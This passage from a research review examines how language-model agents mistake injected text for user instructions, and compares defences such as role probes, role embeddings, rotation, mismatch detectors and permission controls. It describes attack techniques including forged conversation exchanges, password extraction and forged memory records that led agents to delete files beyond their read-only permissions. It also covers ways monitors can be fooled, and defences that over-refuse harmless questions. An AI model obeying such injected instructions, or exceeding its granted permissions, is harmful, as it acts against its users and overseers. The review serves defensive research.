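| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attack-related concepts | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

The first three signals were stronger for successful attacks on both models, and the last two were stronger for failed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the first three reflect how much the injected text influences the reply, while the last two reflect whether the model recognizes an attack, which helps it resist. The exposure probe doesn't fit this account well. It was trained to detect the presence of an injection, nearly the same target as PIShield's, but its signal was stronger for successful attacks.

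The role probe rated successful attacks as more like trusted text than failed ones, which supports Ye and colleagues, but the size of the difference varied by model. It was large on Qwen and small on Gemma, where many injections rated as fairly privileged text still failed. Gupta and Tembey measured Systemness rather than Userness, which may matter because the attacks often imitated users.

The selection of attacks could explain part of the difference on Gemma. To get enough successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions, which added a sentence presenting the injected instruction as authoritative. That sentence could raise Systemness whether or not the perceived role caused the attack to succeed. The stronger versions made up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen, so the larger difference on Qwen is the better evidence.

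The attention signal separated successful attacks from harmless prompts best, but it may be poor evidence of what caused the model to obey. A model has to attend to an instruction to carry it out, so the shift in attention may be the first step of obeying.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained one probe to detect an injection and another to predict whether the model would follow it. Both take as input how the last token of the prompt divides its attention between the developer's instructions and the untrusted data. According to Gupta and Tembey, the first probe detected injections perfectly, but its score had an AUC of only 0.707 for predicting which attacks would succeed, compared with 0.953 for the second probe. So the model's state before it replies contains a good deal of information about whether it will obey, beyond the fact that an injection is present.

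### How much is perception and how much is obedience

No experiment has yet recorded both the perceived source and the model's action in the same trials, along with its response to the same request from its user. Any division between the two failures is therefore rough, but the published figures allow two estimates.

For gpt-oss-20b, the regression predicts that reducing Userness from 0.6 to 0 would lower success from 91% to 21% for framings that name the user, and from 69% to 6% for those that name a tool. If Userness caused all of these drops, the model's perception of the source would account for between three quarters and nine tenths of the successes at a Userness of 0.6. This estimate is probably too high if the framings also affect success in other ways, although noise in the probe would bias it downward.

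In the reasoning audit of Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the model had recognised some risk in 60% of the 494 turns without an effective defence. Misperception alone can't explain the lack of defence in most of these turns, even if the model was sometimes wrong about who had sent the instruction.

Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the contrast. Ye and colleagues deliberately varied the apparent source in their framings. Edelman and colleagues found that whenever an injection imitating a whole conversation succeeded, the model misattributed part of the tool output. Misperception is likely to be the main failure in such attacks. Many of the AgentDojo injections in the audit contained no such imitation, and a weak model may follow an instruction simply because it is there. The audit also excluded injections that the exposure probe missed, and misperception may be more common among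 those.

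## Training and model designs that strengthen the source signal

If a model follows instructions on a web page because it mistakes them for its user's, it needs a better way to identify the source of the text. Stricter rules about whom to obey won't help much. Developers can train the model on examples where only the source determines the right answer, or change its design so that every token is marked with its source. Most defences so far rely on training, which can make a model look secure without making it better at telling roles apart.

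### Refusing whatever the source

Wang and colleagues, who found the start-of-input shortcut, first checked what ordinary safety training teaches. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' instruction hierarchy and wrote 50 test prompts in ten fields, such as finance and law. In each prompt, the system message told the assistant to refuse a certain kind of request, and the user then made such a request. An extra sentence telling the model to drop the restriction appeared either in the user's message, where the model should ignore it, or at the end of the system message, where it had the developer's authority.

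| Share of replies that refused | Override in the user message | Override in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 | 100% | 74% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The original model already refused every time the override came from the user, so training could not improve that. Training mainly made the model stop responding to the sentence's position. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned to recognise attack-like wording instead of roles.

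That is plausible, but the test is small and uses only one override sentence. Refusing is also not clearly wrong when a system message contradicts itself. Still, an ordinary security test would put the override only in the user message, where both models would get almost perfect scores.

### Kinds of task as a stand-in for roles

Wang and colleagues left attacks out of the training data for their Llama-3-8B experiments so that the model could not succeed by recognising attacks. They then tested it on attacks from online games in which players try to make a model reveal its instructions or grant them access.

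The model resisted many of these attacks but failed on some easy ones. In one case, the system message told it to check the user's text for a password. The user asked it to check the grammar of the phrase that signals access, and the model did so, printing the phrase. Similar tasks had appeared in system messages during training, and the model seemed to treat a familiar kind of task as an instruction, whichever message contained it.

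The swap test supports this explanation, since swapping the contents of the two messages hardly changed the output. Training on swapped examples, with answers that followed the new system message, increased resistance to all four sets of attacks.

| Attacks resisted | Before training | First training set | With swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% |
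| TensorTrust, extracting the system message | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| TensorTrust, gaining access | 4% | 33% | 72% |

Tests on the Gandalf attacks alone would have shown little sign of the shortcut in the first version. The swapped examples helped because they broke the link between the kind of task and the role, but the improved model turned out to rely on distance from the start of the input. Wang and colleagues argue that fixing shortcuts one at a time could go on indefinitely. The Qwen3.5-27B experiment supports their concern, because training against one kind of cue gave little protection against the other.

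### Defences that react to surface patterns

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for shortcuts in two published defences, StruQ and SecAlign. Both fine-tune a model to carry out the genuine instruction and ignore injected ones. StruQ trains only on correct answers, while SecAlign trains on pairs of answers, one good and one bad.

In their clearest test, the researchers put two unrelated, harmless questions in one prompt. The table shows how often the models refused each question when both came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

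| Model | Defence | Refused first question | Refused second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

StruQ reduced Llama-3's accuracy on the second question from 62% without a defence to 5%. A likely reason is that injected instructions in the training data usually come after the genuine one, so a model can do well by rejecting whatever comes later.

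Attackers can exploit a similar dependence on position. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-13B to ignore instructions injected into data. With special tokens around each part of the prompt, the model resisted 99% of plain injections at the end of the data, but only 68% when the injection appeared at both the beginning and the end.

Li and colleagues also report that a single word common in attacks can raise false refusals by up to 50 percentage points, but their data don't support an effect that large. The figure comes from LakeraGuard, a separate filter that screens prompts before they reach a model. It rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of a different set of harmless prompts that contained such words. When the researchers removed the words, LakeraGuard still rejected 47.7% of that set, so the words account for only about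 11 points. Removing them had a larger effect on another filter, ProtectAIv2, whose rejections fell from 53.9% to 23.8%. The fine-tuned models rejected at most 15.9% of the prompts with these words.

### A gap in the position numbers

A role tag appears only at the start and end of a message. In the middle of a long web page, the model has to carry the tag's information forward over thousands of tokens, while evidence from the wording is nearby. Several designs therefore mark every token with its source. The serving software sets the mark, so someone who writes a web page can't change it. But the mark depends on the software's records, so an article that a user pasted in would still be marked as user text.

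Wang and colleagues marked the source of each token through its position number, adding a constant d to the position of every token after the system message. If the system message takes up positions 0 to 8 and d = 512, the next token moves from position 9 to position 521. Distances within each message stay the same, but every distance between a user token and a system token grows by 512. These distances matter because in many transformers, including Llama, how strongly a token at position m attends to one at position n depends on the contents of the two tokens and on m − n.

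They set d to 512 for Llama-3-8B and 256 for Gemma-2-9B, based on error on held-out training tasks. The table compares the gap with ordinary fine-tuning and with fine-tuning that also adjusts the vectors of the role tags' special tokens. All the models were trained on the first training set, which has no swapped examples.

| Attacks resisted | Llama: ordinary | Llama: tag vectors | Llama: gap | Gemma: ordinary | Gemma: tag vectors | Gemma: gap |
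|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 93% | 85% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 89% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust, extraction | 33% | 35% | 62% | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| TensorTrust, access | 33% | 32% | 37% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap reduced performance only slightly. Llama checked passwords in harmless messages with 96% accuracy with a gap of 512, compared with 98% after ordinary fine-tuning. The gap needs no new parameters.

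Better training data helped more than the gap. On Llama, the gap raised resistance to the access attacks by 4 points, while swapped examples alone raised it by 39. Models trained with both were less affected by extra sentences at the start of the system message. Wang and colleagues tested only a system message followed by one user message. An agent's input switches between roles many times, so a single gap couldn't mark all the boundaries.

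### A vector for each role

A more direct method gives each role its own vector and adds it to the vector of every token in that role. Wu and colleagues call this instructional segment embedding. For a token x in role h, the input to the first layer becomes

E_token[x] + E_role[h]

where h stands for system, user, data or the model's output. The model learns the role vectors during fine-tuning. For a model with 4,096 numbers per token, four roles add only 16,384 parameters.

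The vectors generally improved resistance to attacks, with average gains of up to 18.7 points in one set of tests on Llama-3-8B. They didn't make the models noticeably worse at following instructions, and in one case the win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older model, rose by 4.1 points. On 691 harmless requests, the share that the model answered rose by about 10 points with one training set and fell slightly with two others.

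Wu and colleagues tested whether the models used the vectors by giving some text the wrong one. When data carried the user's vector, resistance to plain injections fell by 6 to 10 points. The words and tags were the same, so the vector must have affected whether the models obeyed. Resistance was still between 72% and 77%, which suggests that the models also relied on other evidence. Mislabelling the system message as user text lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 12 to 15 points. A model that relies on such vectors depends on the software to assign them correctly.

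Later results are less favourable. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) added the same kind of vector to six models and found no consistent improvement over special tokens and a prompt that explained which part was data.

### Rotating the data

Zverev and colleagues proposed a stronger mark, in which the software rotates the vector of every data token by 90 degrees and leaves instructions unchanged. The rotation swaps neighbouring coordinates and reverses one sign in each pair:

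(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The new vector has the same length as the old one and is perpendicular to it, since −x₁x₂ + x₂x₁ = 0 for each pair. A word in an instruction and the same word on a web page therefore enter the model as very different vectors. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to work with the rotated vectors.

The researchers trained models on ordinary instructions, with no attacks, and then measured how well the models separated instructions from data. To test this, they put an unrelated extra instruction either among the instructions or in the data. The separation score is the share of extra instructions that the model ignored in the data, counting only those it carried out when they were among the instructions. The table also shows the AlpacaEval win rate.

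| Model | Separation: special tokens only | Separation: role vectors | Separation: rotation | Win rate: special tokens only | Win rate: role vectors | Win rate: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 80.3% | 83.3% | 78.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 81.3% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 85.3% | 89.1% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 76.3% | 84.0% | 76.1% |

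The gain in separation was largest on Mistral 7B, at 44 points. But the rotated Mistral followed only 25% of the extra instructions placed in the instruction part of the prompt, down from 45%. Some of its higher separation score may therefore come from following fewer instructions in general. Zverev and colleagues consider the drop an artefact of the measure, because Mistral's AlpacaEval score rose slightly.

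Rotation also made some real attacks less successful. On BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and web pages, the average success rate across the six models fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. It didn't change on RuLES, where a user tries to make the model break a simple rule.

Zverev and colleagues then trained linear probes on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens. Half of the data in the prompts consisted of instructions, so the probes could not rely much on wording. With the rotation, the probes were perfectly accurate at the first layer and stayed more accurate than in the other designs. Role vectors also gave perfect accuracy at first, but it fell to about the ordinary model's level in later layers.

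A further test showed that the model uses this information. The researchers took 1,000 prompts with an extra instruction in the data and removed the rotation from just that instruction. The model then followed it almost twice as often, although its wording and position in the prompt hadn't changed.

### A mark at every layer

A model might also lose track of a mark that it receives only once. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, add a role vector before every layer and once more after the last. If x_ij is the activation of token i at layer j, and k_i is the token's level of authority, the layer receives

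x_ij + S_j[k_i]

Each layer has its own table of vectors, S_j, so the mark can take whatever form is most useful there. In Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and three levels of authority, the tables add 33 × 3 × 4,096 parameters, which is about 0.4 million, or 0.005% of the model.

Kariyappa and Suh tested the design against an attacker with full access to the model, who adjusts a string of 100 tokens step by step until the model is likely to obey the injected instruction. They compared the kinds of training used in StruQ and SecAlign. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

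| Model | Training | Special tokens | Role vectors at the input | Role vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Correct answers | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pairs of answers | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct answers | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pairs of answers | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct answers | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
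| Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs of answers | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Marking the source at every layer did best in all six comparisons. Training also matters a lot. On Llama-3.1-8B, special tokens with training on pairs did almost as well as the every-layer mark with training on correct answers alone. The loss of ability was generally small, and the largest drop on AlpacaEval was 4.2%, for Llama-3.1-8B trained on correct answers.

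This is good evidence that the repeated mark makes a model harder to attack in general. It is weaker evidence about role spoofing, because the optimised string starts as random tokens and doesn't need to resemble a user's message or a role tag. Kariyappa and Suh also tried four handwritten attacks, including one with a forged reply, but these succeeded at most 3.8% of the time even against models without any defence, so there was almost no room for improvement.

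### A separate stream for each role

All of these designs keep the conversation as one sequence, but *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each role its own stream. The input is like a table with one column per role. At each step the model reads a new row, which can contain a word from the user, a word from a document and a word of its own reasoning. It then predicts the next word in each column that it writes. In the museum exchange, the user's question and the web page would be in different columns, and the model could start to reply while it was still reading.

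In the forward pass, a token at row t can attend to tokens in any column, but only in rows before t. Each column counts its positions from zero, and the model adds a learned vector for the column to every token. Text on a web page can imitate a new user message, but it stays in the document column. Because every column starts at position zero, a position near the start no longer suggests that text comes from the system, which should remove the start-of-input shortcut.

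Conversations in this format are rare, so Su and colleagues had language models generate them or convert existing ones. Another model checked that no reply used words the user hadn't yet written. The researchers report stronger resistance to prompt injection, shorter waiting times and largely unchanged task performance. Running several streams takes little extra time, because a model's speed usually depends more on moving its parameters through memory than on calculation. But the format changes the positions, the tags and the training data together, so readers can't tell from a comparison with an ordinary chat model which change increases resistance.

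### Forged exchanges inside marked data

A mark that an attacker can't forge is useful only if the model relies on it. As in the toy training run, ordinary conversations don't train the model to rely on the mark, because the other cues indicate the same source. The best test of whether it does is an injection that imitates a change of speaker inside text marked as data.

Wu and colleagues ran a simple version of this test. The injection contained a forged reply to the user's request, followed by a new instruction under a typed heading. The table shows how often Llama-2-13B resisted the injection. In the first two columns, the genuine headings were also ordinary text, and in the last two they were special tokens.

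| Training data | Text headings | Text headings and role vectors | Special tokens | Special tokens and role vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 4.8% | 5.3% | 7.2% | 40.4% |
| With attacks | 70.2% | 81.7% | 100% | 100% |

Without attacks in the training data, role vectors alone made almost no difference to the model's resistance to attacks, even though they correctly marked every forged token as data. Role vectors and special tokens together helped much more than either did alone, and it isn't clear why. Training on attacks had the largest effect. Combined with special tokens, it raised resistance to 100%, so any further benefit from role vectors couldn't be measured. However, those training attacks also included forged replies.

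Zverev and colleagues tested the same kind of attack on models trained without any attacks. When the forged exchange came at the end of the data, the rotation raised resistance from about 3% or less to about 15% on Llama 3.1 8B, 38% on Llama 2 13B and 55% on Qwen2.5-7B. When the forged exchange appeared at both the beginning and the end, the rotation barely helped the Llama 3.1 model, which resisted 15.9% of attacks with it and 14.9% without it. On Mistral, resistance fell from 98.1% to 76.4%.

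These attacks forge one short exchange in a single-turn prompt, and the models have at most 13 billion parameters. The injections that Edelman and colleagues used against agents imitate longer conversations and would be a harder test. The results so far suggest that developers should mark every token and also train on examples whose typed structure and wording disagree with the marks.

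## What follows for agents that read untrusted content

Better training and source marks help a model identify where text in its input came from. But agents increasingly pass text to one another, and when they do, even an accurate mark can be misleading. According to *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), a coordinator in realistic deployments often sends out specialised worker agents, which pass results to one another before any of them acts.

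### One task, two agents

Suppose the travel assistant's user asks whether a hotel has confirmed a booking. The assistant can't read email, so it sends a request to a second agent that can. The mail agent reads four emails and sends a short summary back to the assistant as a message. One of the emails is from a stranger who asks for a copy of the user's passport.

The table follows the text through one plausible arrangement.

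| Step | Role tag | What the software knows | What the model must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's question reaches the assistant | User | Which account sent it | Whether the user wrote all of it |
| The assistant's request reaches the mail agent | User | Which agent sent it, and for whom | Whether outside text influenced it |
| The emails reach the mail agent | Tool | The mail server and the sender's address | Whether any sentence comes from the user |
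| The summary reaches the assistant | Tool | Which agent wrote it, and which emails that agent had read | Which sentences repeat something from an email |

The software assembles all of these inputs, so it can keep an exact record of them until a model writes something new. The record shows that the mail agent had read four emails, but not which of them a given sentence in the summary relies on.

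The mail agent also receives its request with a genuine user tag, although no person wrote it. If a web page had already taken control of the assistant, the page's instruction could reach the mail agent with real special tokens and a user's authority. *PCM* (2026) describes a similar case in which one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order. The second agent pays even if the first fell for an injection, mistook a failed tool call for a success, or never sent the message. Every later agent then builds on the false claim that the second agent accepted.

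### How a paraphrase changes the evidence

The mail agent could report that an email from an unknown sender asks for a passport copy, which keeps the source. Or it could report that the hotel needs a passport copy to hold the room. The second version drops the sender's address and the style of the email, and presents the stranger's request as a fact in the voice of a trusted agent. Its new tag correctly names the mail agent as the source of the report, but doesn't show that the request came from the stranger.

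The effect on the assistant is an inference from experiments with single models. In Ye and colleagues' tests, assistant replies placed inside tool tags still registered mainly as assistant text, so the assistant may treat the summary more like its own conclusion than outside text. Their rewording experiment also showed that a language model can change a passage's perceived role by rewriting it, though those passages were forged reasoning rather than emails.

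Paraphrasing could also stop some attacks. A summary will probably leave out typed imitations of role tags, and the mail agent may ignore the request. I expect paraphrasing to remove attacks that depend on exact wording more often than those that depend on a plausible claim. Filters that search for suspicious phrases would find fewer matches in the summary than in the original email.

Recent work on messages between agents has concentrated on protocols and record-keeping. Nobody seems to have directly measured how an assistant identifies the source of a request when another agent relays it. Researchers could plant the same request in many emails, have a mail agent either quote or summarise them, and compare where the assistant thinks the request came from and what it does in each case.

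### Requests that return from memory

An agent may also save the summary and read it a week later, in a conversation that doesn't contain the email. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record evidence, recommends recording with each memory whether it came from trusted evidence or from unsupported or injected content. For messages between agents, it recommends recording which agent introduced, verified, reused or amplified a claim.

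Leong tested how a saved record affects an agent's actions. In all 600 trials, the system message gave the agent read-only access and the user asked it to delete files; only the saved record varied. When the record claimed that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised, the agent tried to delete the files in 53 of 150 trials. It never tried when the record gave a practical reason for the deletion, when the record prohibited the deletion, or when there was no record.

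Almost all of the 53 cases came from GPT-4.1-mini, which made the call every time. GPT-5.1 made it in 3 of 50 trials and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-4.1-mini may have correctly identified the record as text from memory and treated it as true, rather than mistaking it for a system message.

In another test, the system message allowed deletion, and memory contained a colleague's casual request to delete files, with a reason but no claim of authority. Each of the ten models deleted files in 71 to 150 of 150 trials. Leong interprets this as readiness to act on unverified memory rather than as rule-breaking, since no rule prohibited deletion.

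In a larger test, Leong gave 29 models 50 wordings of a forged deletion order, alongside a genuine record containing an instruction to preserve the files. The average success rate depended heavily on the definition of success.

| What counted as carrying out the order | Average rate |
|---|---|
| A delete call on the protected folder or something inside it | 1.21% |
| The same, or a delete call on a folder that contains it | 12.9% |
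| Any delete call | 20.2% |

Leong chose the first rule before collecting the data and the second afterwards. The second is still the better measure of danger, because deleting a parent folder would normally delete the protected one too. The test used a simulated file system, so no model deleted any real files. Without the forged order, all three rates were below 1%.

The wording mattered too. GPT-5.5 never obeyed a version of the instructions that conspicuously claimed system authority, but it carried out a calm maintenance request without such claims 84% of the time. The model seems to have rejected instructions for their suspicious wording rather than their unverified source.

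The arrangement of the messages also changed the results, in opposite directions on different models. When the conversation ended with a user message instead of a tool result, the attack's success rate rose from 19.2% to 54.8% on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and fell from 28.8% to 5.2% on GPT-4.1-mini. The two arrangements also differed in other ways, including the role that carried the attack, so the last message may not have caused these changes.

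### Comparing the true role with the perceived one

When text comes straight from a tool, the software has the correct role label for it, whereas most safety monitors have no correct answer to check against. Edelman and colleagues use these labels to detect role spoofing. They compare each token's true role with the perceived role that a role probe reads from the model's activations, and flag any mismatch.

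While the model reads a tool result, the probe scores how strongly each token registers as something other than tool output. The detector flags the message if its highest token score exceeds a threshold. It uses the highest score rather than the average because an attacker could lower the average with padding. For example, if 20 of an email's 400 tokens score 0.95 and the rest score 0.02, the average is about 0.07. Adding 4,000 harmless tokens that also score 0.02 lowers the average to about 0.02 but leaves the maximum at 0.95.

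The method adds little computation, since the model produces the activations anyway.

Edelman and colleagues compared their detector with three others on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B:

- The best of their single-message role probes, which follow Ye and colleagues' method.
- A probe trained to separate clean tool results from injected ones, using both misleading content and imitation markers.
- The same kind of injection probe, trained only on misleading content.

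The clean test data came from 2,156 agent runs and conversations. The attacks included one on AgentDojo and seven designs in the researchers' own test environment, which ranged from misleading content alone to full imitations of chat markers. The researchers ran each attack eight times and kept only those that fooled the model at least once, since a detector matters most when the model fails. This left 3,909 attacks for Gemma and 6,743 for Qwen.

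Their detector did best over the range of false-positive rates from 0% to 1%. On both models, it could catch more than 99% of the attacks without flagging any clean message in the test data. The injection probe trained only on misleading content did worse than the one also trained on imitation markers.

A detector's performance at low false-positive rates matters because attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads a million tool results, 100 of which contain role spoofing, and the detector catches 99 of those 100. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would also flag about 10,000 harmless results, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 9% of its alarms would be real.

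The detector produced no false positives in the test, but its true false-positive rate could still be above zero. A detector that wrongly flagged one clean case in 1,000 would have about a 12% chance of getting through 2,156 independent cases without an error.

The injection probes did worse than the role probe even though they were trained on conversations from the same test environment that supplied most of the attacks. One plausible reason is that a role probe never learns the wording of particular attacks, so new wording doesn't make it less accurate. But the role probe was also trained on more than 100 times as many documents as each injection probe, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data.

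### Asking the model who sent a passage

A simpler monitor would prompt the model to label each passage with its source. Edelman and colleagues tried this first, and it worked on ordinary attacks.

However, this kind of monitor has to ask the model an extra question about each passage, which takes a lot of computation. The model has also already read the attacker's text when it answers, so the monitor missed most injections that also told the model how to answer. The role probes still caught these injections.

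Leong found a related weakness when asking ten models to check saved records for false claims of authority. With one wording of the request, GPT-4.1-mini expressed doubt about a forged record in 141 of 150 trials and deleted files in only 6. In a longer version, Leong asked whether the claims seemed authentic or fabricated and ended by telling the model to continue with the user's request. GPT-4.1-mini then never expressed doubt and deleted files every time.

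The models also raised false alarms when asked to check a harmless maintenance note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed suspicion in all 150 trials, Claude Sonnet 5 in 101 and GPT-5.5 in 54. Two judge models labelled the responses, and no person checked the labels. The trials also tested whether models think a claim is genuine, rather than who they think sent a message. Still, a monitor whose answer changes this much with the wording of the question would be hard to rely on.

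### Attacks without a mismatch

Mismatch detection catches only role spoofing, as Edelman and colleagues acknowledge. If a model correctly recognises a request as web page text and obeys it anyway, the true and perceived roles match, so the detector flags nothing. It also misses a malicious line in an article that the user pasted in, because the software records the whole message as the user's.

The mail agent's summary would probably cause a different problem. If the software delivers it as a user or assistant message, its assistant-like style may match the tag closely enough that the probe doesn't flag it. If it arrives as a tool result, the probe may classify even an honest summary as assistant text and raise a false alarm. The probe responds to imitated assistant text inside tool results, but Edelman and colleagues didn't test summaries from other agents.

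The experiments also didn't test an attacker who adjusts the text to lower the probe's score. Such an attacker would have a harder task than one who only has to fool the model, because the text must still look enough like a user's message for the model to obey it. But the model might represent the text's role in ways that the probe doesn't read, and the attacker might be able to use those to fool the model while keeping the probe's score low.

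### What developers run and report

Edelman and colleagues report that Anthropic uses linear probes to detect and flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5. This approach resembles the injection probes in their comparison more than it resembles a check for mismatched roles. They hope developers will adopt their method, which suggests they don't know of any developers who have.

Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has added classifiers that read activations to its safeguards, but they are used to detect cyber abuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also monitors all tool use by the deployed model for misaligned behaviour. Such monitoring might detect the harmful action that follows an injection, even if it can't identify who asked for that action.

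The table gives recent injection results for deployed models, most of them from the developers' system cards. The tests differ, so only rows that use the same test can be compared fairly.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, no added safeguards | 31.5% per attempt | Adaptive |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, with safeguards | 0.5% per attempt | Adaptive |
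| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | Probably the same as for Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts | Repeated attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injections by GPT-Red | 3.77% per attempt | Adaptation to the model unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injections by GPT-Red | 0.21% per attempt | Adaptation to the model unclear |

VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.8 figures from Anthropic's system card of May 2026, and The Decoder reported the figures for Opus 5. The Opus 4.8 figures are for a model that reasons before acting, and they show how much of a product's security can come from safeguards around the model. With safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser test was already close to zero, so if the zero for Opus 5 also includes safeguards, the improvement in that test is small. In Gray Swan's test, the rate fell from 5.5% for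 Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

The OpenAI figures come from attacks by GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company also uses in training. GPT-Red did far better than human testers in an earlier OpenAI comparison, succeeding in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 while they succeeded in 13%. But Astra's training included attacks from the GPT-Red approach, so the result may partly reflect familiarity with that attacker. OpenAI describes its multi-turn jailbreak attackers as adaptive, but it's unclear from its account of the injection test whether GPT-Red adjusted its attacks to Astra.

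TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages aren't the probability of a breach in practice. Attackers can choose easier targets and try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 50% chance in 330. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may notice and block repeated attempts, but an attacker can send the same email to thousands of agents.

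These results don't necessarily conflict with Edelman and colleagues' finding that Opus 5 obeyed injected requests about as often as requests from its user. In system card tests, the attacker usually wants something harmful, which a well-trained model may refuse no matter who asks. An attacker with a harmless-looking goal, such as changing a meeting time, may succeed much more often than the attackers in those tests.

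Willison (2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret from an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, in which 6,000 attempts failed. He thinks training has made injections much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where one successful injection could cause irreversible damage. The latest figures here are from September, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

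### Permissions that follow the source

Software can limit the damage from an injection regardless of what the model perceives, for example by restricting what an agent may do after it reads outside text. If the mail agent can read email but not send it, a malicious email can't make it forward anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends splitting the work between two models, so that the one that reads untrusted content never has permission to use tools.

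The restriction also has to cover the summary. A cautious rule gives every output the lowest level of trust among the inputs that could have influenced it:

trust(output) = min(trust(input₁), …, trust(inputₙ))

If the mail agent read one email from a stranger, its whole summary is trusted only as much as the stranger, however confident the wording. The rule does not rely on the model, but it is crude, because an agent that has read one untrusted page would lose most of its permissions for the rest of the task, even if the page had no effect on its work.

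A system called CaMeL avoids much of this by separating the plan from the data. A planning model turns the user's request into a small program without reading any emails. An interpreter runs this program, records where each value came from, and checks the rules before each tool call. In the hotel example, the program might find the latest email from the hotel, extract the booking status and show it to the user. An email could supply a false status, but it couldn't add a step that sends the passport.

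*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends this to several agents. When one agent passes an untrusted value to another, the interpreter sends it separately from the trusted instructions, and the second agent's planner never receives its content. The value keeps a record of its source, so each agent can apply the same rules. This addresses the paraphrase problem because the stranger's request remains an untrusted value instead of becoming part of a trusted agent's instructions.

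The paper's evaluations used a trivial security policy, so they don't test how well more specific rules work, such as a ban on sending files to an address found in an email. The design is also less suited to tasks whose steps the planner can't know in advance. If the user asks the agent to follow whatever set-up steps a web page gives, someone has to decide how much authority to give the page.

### Enforcement outside the model

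Leong built a monitor that makes two checks outside the model. First, it checks that each saved record has a valid signature, which a program computes with a secret key, and discards any record without one before the model can read it. Second, it checks that each delete call has a token that permits deletion in a particular folder. The software issues these tokens and never shows them to the model.

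The test had 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. In 750 of them, the record was forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned, and the monitor rejected it every time. Those 750 trials ended before any model ran, so they show only that the code worked as designed.

In the other trials, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted folder, and the monitor blocked every attempt. In 34 of these attempts, the path led through a link inside the permitted folder that pointed outside it. A simpler check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34, so protection outside the model also depends on how the check is designed.

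The most relevant result for delegated agents comes from 42 trials in which a validly signed record contained a malicious request to delete something inside the permitted folder. The models carried out the deletion in 31 trials. The signature was genuine and the folder was allowed, so the deletion broke none of the monitor's rules.

A signed summary from the mail agent would have the same weakness. The signature would prove that the mail agent sent it, but not that the user wanted what it requested. The protocol in *PCM* goes further by attaching log records to each claim in a message. These records would help if the mail agent reported a refund or a tool call that never happened. If the agent accurately reported a false statement from an email, the log would show only that the email arrived.

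Tighter limits can also prevent useful work. In 150 trials with legitimate deletions, the agents deleted at least one permitted file in 120. Many of the failures came from a short limit on the length of Claude's replies. With longer replies allowed, the agents deleted at least one permitted file in 144 trials. Malicious deletions inside the permitted folder also rose, from 31 to 36 of 42, so making an agent better at completing its tasks may also make it better at completing an attacker's.

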